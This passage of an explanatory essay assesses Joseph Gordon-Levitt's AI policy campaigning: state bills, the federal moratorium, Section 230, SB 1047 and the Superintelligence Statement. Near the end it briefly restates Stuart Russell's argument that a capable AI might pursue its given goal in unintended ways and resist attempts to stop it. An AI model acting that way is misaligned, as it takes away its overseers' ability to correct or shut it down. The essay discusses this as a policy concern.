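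Gordon-Levitt attacked Newsom's motives. TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Slams Gavin Newsom as 'Too Scared'* quotes him as saying that Google, Meta and OpenAI had launched super PACs worth "hundreds of millions of dollars", and that Newsom feared the companies would spend that money against him when he ran for president.

Gordon-Levitt was right about Meta, which had announced in August that it would put tens of millions of dollars into a super PAC focused on California (Sludge, 2025). The other new super PAC, Leading the Future, started with $100 million in commitments. SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) lists its backers as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the search company Perplexity. Neither Google nor OpenAI is among them. According to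 Gizmodo, OpenAI later said it had never donated to a super PAC, which implies that Brockman and his wife gave their own money. Gordon-Levitt's claim was about the company, though voters may reasonably care what its president funds.

He had been more careful in the *Times* video, where he referred to "big names in Silicon Valley, including Meta" and "up to" $200 million. Leading the Future and its affiliates entered 2026 with $49.6 million in hand, according to filings described in Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026).

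Gordon-Levitt's only evidence that Newsom acted out of fear was the timing. Newsom signed several other AI bills that autumn, including one on the largest developers (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership in protecting children*, 2025). A governor afraid of the industry's money would probably have been more cautious.

### The federal moratorium

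Congress, meanwhile, was considering whether states should be able to pass such laws. The 2025 budget bill, known as the One Big Beautiful Bill, at one stage included a ten-year freeze on state and local laws regulating AI models, AI systems and automated decisions. MacKenzie's *GOP State Lawmakers Push Back on AI Law Moratorium* reported that Republican legislators from Utah, Ohio, Tennessee and other states held a press conference to oppose it. On 30 June Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz proposed shortening the freeze to five years and exempting laws that protected children, artists and workers. Public Citizen's *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium 'Revision'* (2025) argued that the change fixed nothing. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

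There is no clear record of Gordon-Levitt opposing the moratorium before that vote. A reader warned about it in the comments on one of his newsletter posts, but his first known statement dates from November, when Republicans tried again.

On 17 November 2025, according to the Center for American Progress, news broke that House Republican leaders might add a similar provision to the annual defense bill. President Trump called for a single federal standard the next day. Gordon-Levitt posted a video a day later, on about 19 November, judging by Buckley's *Republicans are trying to "sneak" another AI moratorium*. In the video, published in his newsletter as *AI companies are being sneaky*, he said that chatbots preying on children were not a matter of national defense and that Utah would lose the power to protect its children, and he urged viewers to call their representatives. He also said Congress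 had dropped the summer attempt because it was so unpopular.

The warning about Utah was fair if the new provision was as broad as he described. It would have been much less fair if the provision was like the 30 June text, which exempted child protection laws. He has not said whether he would accept a moratorium with exemptions that worked.

Congress left the provision out of the defense bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed agencies to withhold money, including funds for rural broadband, from states that kept laws the administration considered burdensome. Lawsuits and lost funding can make a state law expensive to keep even while it remains in force. By June 2026 there was another moratorium proposal. *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium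 Policy*, from Senator Mike Moore's office, condemned it. Congress had not enacted a moratorium by then, and it is unclear how far the latest proposal has advanced since.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng made a serious case for a moratorium in July 2025, in *How The U.S. "One Big Beautiful Bill" Will Shape AI Regulation* (Ng, 2025). He argued that when a technology is new and poorly understood, companies can exaggerate its dangers and lobby for rules that hurt their competitors, especially developers who release models openly. In his view, states have fewer resources than the federal government to see through this, which leads to a patchwork of laws that businesses of every size struggle to follow. He thought a pause would give regulators time to learn. Ng conceded that ten years might be too long, and suggested that a two-year moratorium covering only the most problematic proposals would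 have had a better chance of passing.

Ng mainly objects to laws that regulate the technology itself. He accepts limits on harmful applications, such as a ban on non-consensual deepfake pornography, and Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, makes the same distinction. A law about romantic chatbots for children is much closer to the kind Ng accepts. His own evidence also shows that states can learn without a moratorium, since he praises Texas for scaling back an AI bill once its regulators understood the subject better. His argument about the patchwork of state laws is stronger. Sanders and Schneier, in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, reply that this argument "doesn't pass the smell test" and that states are closer to their citizens' interests, but a two-person company with users in fifty states would still need a lawyer to help it comply with the different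 laws.

Gordon-Levitt heard a version of this argument at Fortune's conference, where he had asked whether anyone favoured "erotic content for 8-year-olds". Stephen Messer of the software company Collective[i] told him from the audience that his arguments were falling apart in a room full of AI people. Messer said that privacy rules had destroyed the American facial recognition industry and that China had taken the lead within six months. Gordon-Levitt answered that opponents of regulation often cherry-pick bad laws to oppose all laws. He agreed that the United States should not cede ground and called for a middle ground.

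His answer was right, since one bad law does not discredit every other, but he did not test Messer's account of facial recognition or explain how to tell a good law from a bad one. He could have replied that keeping chatbots from flirting with children would set the United States back very little in any race with China. His question has a similar weakness to Messer's example. Nearly everyone would answer no, but that doesn't settle which law to pass or whether a state should write it.

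### Utah's HB 286

On 27 January 2026, Gordon-Levitt testified for Utah's HB 286, sponsored by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia. The bill covered companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million that had trained a model with at least 10^26 computing operations. As set out in the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), it would require them to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Those whose chatbots had at least a million monthly users and were likely to attract minors would also need a child protection plan. The bill would protect whistleblowers and set penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

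The bill was modest for someone who thinks companies cannot be left to write their own rules, because it let them draft their own safety plans. It legally required them to publish those plans and follow them. That would have been some improvement, since parents learned of Meta's chatbot rules only through a leak. Fiefia had already dropped a mandatory outside audit, according to Route Fifty's *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans for children* (2026). An opponent from the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told the hearing that the definitions were still too vague, Deseret News reported. The committee approved the bill unanimously.

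The Trump administration stopped Utah's HB 286 without a moratorium. On 12 February, the White House's one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda, but gave no legal reason. KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) reported that Governor Cox objected to the interference. The House majority leader nevertheless set the bill aside, and it never received a final vote, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). PYMNTS reported that the House speaker, Mike Schultz, told reporters he could understand concerns about a state legislating on national security. He was probably referring to the bill's catastrophic-risk provisions. If so, combining them with child protection may have hurt the child-protection provisions, which Gordon-Levitt talked about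 most.

Utah's HB 438, a separate bill on companion chatbots, passed the House 68 to 1 but fell three votes short in the Senate, as KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* reported. Neither bill had passed when the session ended on 6 March.

### Section 230

A week after his Utah testimony, Gordon-Levitt went to Washington to oppose a federal law that already limits what states can do. Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act protects websites from most liability for what their users post and overrides conflicting state laws. On 4 February 2026 he spoke in favor of a bill by Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, that would end this protection within two years. He published the speech as *Senators are people too*. He argued that early websites were neutral, like telephone companies, but that today's platforms amplify whatever holds attention, and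 he wanted the bill to pass 100 to 0.

The history is wrong, as Techdirt's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Goes To Washington DC, Gets Section 230 Completely Backwards* (2026) explained. Before 1996, a judge had held the online service Prodigy responsible for users' posts because it moderated its forums. Congress wrote Section 230 so that websites could remove some posts without becoming liable for the rest. Techdirt also argued that repeal would help the largest companies, such as Meta, because small competitors could not afford the legal costs. It estimated that getting a meritless suit dismissed costs $100,000 to $200,000 with Section 230 and at least $5 million without it.

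The historical mistake does not refute the idea that platforms should be responsible for what their algorithms promote. The point about cost is a stronger objection, and Gordon-Levitt largely accepted it a week later. In *Explaining My Section 230 Speech*, he said he wanted to reform the law but keep some of its protections, and that without them legal bills could have put HitRecord out of business. He supported repeal as a way to force technology companies to negotiate. Following an article by Jaron Lanier, Audrey Tang and Allison Stanger, he proposed separating what people say from what a platform amplifies for profit.

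The strategy is risky because, if Congress passed the bill and then failed to agree on a replacement, websites like HitRecord would lose their protection along with Meta, and Meta could withstand the loss for longer. Human rights groups objected more broadly, warning in an open letter published by Fight for the Future that repeal would endanger young people, activists and journalists. In March Gordon-Levitt posted a conversation about the law with Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union and the Bloomberg journalist Olivia Carville.

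Repealing Section 230 might also do little about the chatbots that had prompted his campaign, because the law covers material that somebody else provides, while a chatbot produces its own replies. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, drew this distinction when Reuters showed her what Meta's rules allowed, and said the legal questions were still unanswered.

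## Catastrophic risk and superintelligence

Gordon-Levitt campaigned for a law on AI disasters a year before he criticised Meta's chatbots. Some coverage misses this. TheWrap's October 2025 article *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Calls to Stop AI Superintelligence Development* said he had become an outspoken opponent of AI "in recent months" and began its account of his campaigning with the Meta video.

### California's SB 1047

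State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have covered AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. It aimed to prevent disasters such as a biological attack or the sabotage of a power grid. Developers would have had to test these models for safety, guard them against theft and keep a way to shut them down. The attorney general would have seen each developer's safety plan and could have sued the developer if a model under its control did damage or put the public in imminent danger.

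Both houses of the legislature passed the bill by wide margins. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Elon Musk's xAI supported it and Anthropic came to support it after legislators adopted its suggestions, according to Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten.

In the last week of September 2024, more than 125 people in film, television and music urged Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047, an AI safety bill. Government Technology's *Celebrities Urge California Governor to Sign AI Safety Bill* lists Gordon-Levitt among them, along with J.J. Abrams, Shonda Rhimes and Jane Fonda. Newsom had just signed bills giving actors more control over digital copies of themselves. In their letter, the signatories thanked him for protecting artists and described SB 1047 as "about protecting everyone". In his own statement, Gordon-Levitt rewrote Silicon Valley's motto "Move fast and break things"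 as "Move as fast as we can while being careful not to break anything."

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt responded in *Governor Newsom’s Veto on the AI Bill Was a Mistake*, which argued for precaution. They wrote that AI threatened actors' livelihoods but that other risks were more alarming. More than a hundred current and former employees of the leading AI companies, they noted, had warned that models might soon make biological weapons easier to obtain, and prominent AI scientists had ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. As an example of harm that cannot be undone, the essay cited PFAS, the "forever chemicals" whose makers had fought off regulation by pointing to the chemicals' economic value. It concluded that governments should act before a disaster, just as drivers wear seat belts without expecting to crash.

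The two actors conceded that the veto might not lead to a catastrophe any time soon, so they needed only to show that the experts' worry was reasonable and that the precaution was worth its drawbacks. The essay supports the first point much better than the second. A seat belt has few drawbacks, but the opponents' main complaint was that SB 1047 would greatly reduce innovation. The essay's answer, that safety rules would push companies to innovate in safety, is true but doesn't show how much other work would suffer.

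The essay also omits the main objection in Newsom's veto letter. He wrote that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Alexander doubted that anyone really held this view, since most opponents wanted small models left alone. Newsom had a point, because a modest model built for biology could be more dangerous than a huge one built for conversation. But that is a reason to pass a second law covering such models rather than to veto the first.

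In a 2024 essay on SB 1047, Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt told readers to "follow the money". They had better grounds for this than Gordon-Levitt had a year later, when he accused Newsom of fearing super PACs. The investor Ron Conway, who apparently lobbied against the bill, had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall vote in 2021. The donation gave Newsom a reason to listen to Conway, but it doesn't show that he acted on it. The essay said that 77% of Californians approved of the bill in polls, which is probably too high. In a poll with a question that supporters and opponents agreed was fairly worded, 62% were in favour and 25% against.

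A year later Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53. Its main provisions require AI companies to be open about their safety protocols, create a system for reporting critical safety incidents, and protect whistleblowers, according to *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, a newsletter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology.

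### Is he an effective altruist?

In his essay on SB 1047, Alexander called Gordon-Levitt "a long-time effective altruist". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. "Long-time" is accurate, since Gordon-Levitt went to one of the movement's conferences in 2016, after a friend invited him and his wife, and spoke at another in 2017. He said there that he admired the idea of looking for what does the most good instead of what makes the best story.

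It is harder to confirm that he is an effective altruist. In 2017 he spoke as an admirer from show business advising the movement on publicity, which doesn't establish that he belonged to it. He has a firmer tie to RadicalxChange, a foundation interested in new forms of ownership and democracy, whose board he joined in March 2025 (RadicalxChange, *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Joins Our Board*, 2025). He also signed the Future of Life Institute's Superintelligence Statement, which is a much weaker tie than a board seat.

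The label affects how people read his support for SB 1047. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy whom Alexander quotes, complained that the actors who backed the bill knew little about catastrophic risk and simply disliked AI. That may have been true of some of them, but it describes Gordon-Levitt poorly. He had been around people for eight years who worry about catastrophic risk, and he says he likes the technology. Alexander counted him among a few "consistent allies" in show business.

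Gordon-Levitt told a conference in 2017 that rational argument does not reach a mass audience, and that people who want to reach one should tell emotional stories and repeat two or three points. He has campaigned that way ever since, with talk of eight-year-olds and serfs. The reasons he gives in a short video are therefore probably the ones he expects to persuade people, and may not cover everything he believes. He also said in 2017 that a warning in a film can trivialise a danger as easily as draw attention to it. His next film as a director is a thriller that reportedly focuses on AI.

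### The Superintelligence Statement

The Future of Life Institute released the Superintelligence Statement on 22 October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions are met:

1. "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
2. "strong public buy-in"

The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It lists concerns including people becoming economically obsolete, losses of freedom and control, risks to national security and human extinction.

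The signatories had little else in common. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed. So did Prince Harry, evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope on AI, and some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Almost 65,000 people had signed by the end of October. The count on the Statement's website later reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

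The institute released a national poll at the same time. Its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), reported that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 73% wanted robust regulation. Only 5% supported the unregulated development then under way. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, inferred from this that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because someone can want more regulation and still want the United States to develop superintelligence first, and some of the 95% may have had no opinion. The 64% figure, still a clear majority, is the fairer measure of support for a prohibition.

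### His reasons for signing

Gordon-Levitt explained his decision in a video on X. He said he wants AI to cure diseases and strengthen national security, but asked why companies couldn't build a separate tool for each job instead of "one big product that does everything." His answer was that one big product will make more money. He said technology companies mean this kind of product when they talk about superintelligence, and that it would imitate a person, seduce children, turn everyone into "slop junkies" and undermine democracy.

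Gordon-Levitt's preference for specific tools matches the institute's press release, which calls for controllable AI that solves particular problems in health, energy and education. His fear of authoritarianism matches the concern about lost freedoms in the Statement. But the preamble does not mention companion chatbots, advertising or low-quality AI content, and he did not mention extinction or loss of control in the remarks that TheWrap and the institute published.

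Prohibiting superintelligence would do little about the harms Gordon-Levitt described. The chatbots that Meta's rules allowed to flirt with children were far from superintelligent, and a superintelligent system that designed medicines might never talk to a child. California's AB 1064, the chatbot bill that Newsom vetoed, would have addressed his complaint much more directly.

Gordon-Levitt had some excuse for conflating superintelligence with companion chatbots, because the "personal superintelligence" that Mark Zuckerberg had promised does sound like one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the word famous, used it to mean an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. The mathematician I. J. Good had already described an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965. Bostrom warned that such a system could destroy humanity if its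 makers failed to control it, though he also thought it could do enormous good. The Statement is about something close to Bostrom's concept, while Gordon-Levitt's description better fits Zuckerberg's product.

He is partly right about the money. A company can sell one general model to programmers, schools and hospitals without paying to train a new one each time. But general models also have a technical advantage, because what a model learns from one subject often helps it with another. Specialised tools can still be excellent. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won two of its makers a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024. So his alternative is realistic for some problems, but for others, giving up general models would sacrifice some of the benefits he wants.

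### Objections to the Statement

Some commenters on Gordon-Levitt's HITRECORD post about the petition thanked him and agreed completely. Others thought the petition was pointless or mistaken. Their objections did not depend on who had signed it, unlike Ball's complaint about actors or Meta's complaint about Gordon-Levitt's marriage.

One reader argued that China, Russia and even friendly countries would carry on, so stopping would only leave the United States behind. The Statement names no country and does not call for the United States alone to stop. But its most serious practical problem is that it does not explain how countries would agree on a prohibition or check that others were complying. A law that bound only American companies would leave Chinese ones free to continue.

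Another reader said superintelligence was impossible because intelligence means solving problems for a desired effect, and computers have no desires. Tegmark took the opposite view in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025). He said that intelligence is information processing and the brain is a biological computer, so it must be possible to build other computers that are far smarter. The Statement defines superintelligence by performance, so a computer would not need desires to qualify. The mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 make it hard to believe that AI has a fixed ceiling at the human level, although they do not show that it outperforms people at everything.

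Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* makes a related objection, that "you can't ban something that doesn't exist". It criticizes a proposed international treaty, not the Statement, but the objection would apply to both. The objection is wrong as a general rule. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibited nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had stationed one there, and a ban is easier to agree on before anyone depends on what it forbids.

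A ban on something that doesn't exist needs a clear definition, but the Statement's wording is vague. Its preamble refers to "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the institute's press release says "most". As AI improves, there could be several years of products that meet the second definition but not the first. The Statement also does not say who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus, or what would count as public buy-in. Even its supporters differ on whether to call it a ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", while the institute's newsletter called it a ban.

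A one-sentence petition can leave such details to legislators, and this one would probably have attracted fewer signatures if it had included them. But anyone turning it into law would have to start with a measurable limit, such as SB 1047's computing-power threshold, and then explain why systems above it were dangerous.

### The "Hiroshima moment"

About three weeks after signing, Gordon-Levitt told the Web Summit in Lisbon that AI was advancing "really well" but gradually, and that there would be no "Hiroshima moment". He was answering an argument he had heard a prominent Silicon Valley figure make to a room of filmmakers and executives, that AI companies would lose to China if they took the time to arrange payment for creative work.

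Gordon-Levitt traced this argument to a comparison with the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb. According to that comparison, whoever first builds AI as capable as a person can push a button and win. He saw a "kernel of truth" in it, since he wants democracies to compete with China, but he expected economies to absorb AI gradually. The history supports him more than he noticed. Many of the project's scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first, but it never came close and surrendered before the Americans tested theirs.

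His reply works well against the claim that companies cannot afford to pay for training data. If no single moment decides the AI race, a company can spend some of its revenue on writers and musicians without losing. The reply is a weaker defence of the Statement, because a prohibition would hold back development far more than a royalty would. A country that stopped for ten years could fall far behind even if no single moment were decisive.

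Someone who expects gradual progress can still support a prohibition, because gradual progress can also end in catastrophe and the Statement's case does not depend on a sudden leap. Slow progress even helps the case in one way, since it gives scientists time to study each system and governments time to negotiate. But it also makes the prohibition harder to write. If each model is only a little better than the last, there is no obvious point at which a company has started to build superintelligence.

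Gordon-Levitt's other claim in Lisbon, that models contain no intelligence except what people put into them, is harder to reconcile with his signature. If it were true, it is hard to see how a model could outperform everyone. He could answer that a system combining the knowledge of millions of people might outperform any one of them, but then the system would be doing something that no person did.

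The word "gradual" fits the pattern of progress since then, but not its pace. METR, an independent group that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its mostly software-based tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for the best public models. Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold in a year, so another year at that rate would bring the length to nearly seven working weeks.

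No Hiroshima moment had come by the end of 2026, so his forecast has held up to that extent. But the trend, though steady, is so fast that regulators have much less time than "bit by bit" suggests. Progress may also not stay steady. Many people who expect a sudden leap think it will come when AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, and progress could look quite smooth until then.

### What worries him most in 2026

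In March 2026 the United Nations named Gordon-Levitt a global advocate for digital governance. The Internet Governance Forum's *UN Global Advocate for Human-centric Digital Governance* describes the position as a voluntary, public-facing role meant to help people understand digital technology, so it gives him no power to make rules. In July he sent a video of under three minutes to a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva. *Message by Joseph Gordon-Levitt, Global Advocate for Human-centric Digital Governance* (Gordon-Levitt, 2026) calls for policies that are effective, enforceable and fair. A ban on superintelligence would need to be all three, and its supporters have explained least how it would be enforced across borders.

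His language about companies also became harsher. Fortune reported that in December 2025 he asked why AI companies should not have to follow any laws, a question that exaggerated their freedom from the law. In September 2026, Dodds reported his remark that the law should be shutting AI companies down. Taken literally, this goes further than the Statement, which would let companies keep selling the AI they already have.

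In an interview with *The New York Times* that October, he called the fear that AI will wipe out humanity justified, but said he worried more about the decline of democracy and of human empathy, according to Interia Film's *Aktor boi się rozwoju sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), a Polish account of the interview. He also said AI companies were betting that they would take over the entire economy, which "would be totalitarianism", as quoted in The A.V. Club's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt, in his new U.N.-appointed role, addresses AI impact* (2026). That article gently mocked him as a "humble champion" but did not dispute his claims.

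When asked why anyone should listen to an actor, Gordon-Levitt agreed that they shouldn't, and recommended Bengio's work and Russell's book *Human Compatible*. He offered himself as a "shortcut" for people who did not want to do the reading. He said people should not be scared of an AI but "concerned about the people building AI" (Ray, 2026, *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Sounds the Alarm on AI Models*). This leaves out Russell's argument that a sufficiently capable machine could be dangerous even if its builders meant well, because it might pursue the goal they gave it in ways they never intended and resist attempts to stop it.

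Because of this ranking, the Statement's second condition, public buy-in, matters most to him. Scientific agreement that a superintelligent system was controllable would answer much of Russell's worry but not Gordon-Levitt's, because the company that built the system might be the one controlling it. Only public buy-in gives people a chance to refuse that company's control.
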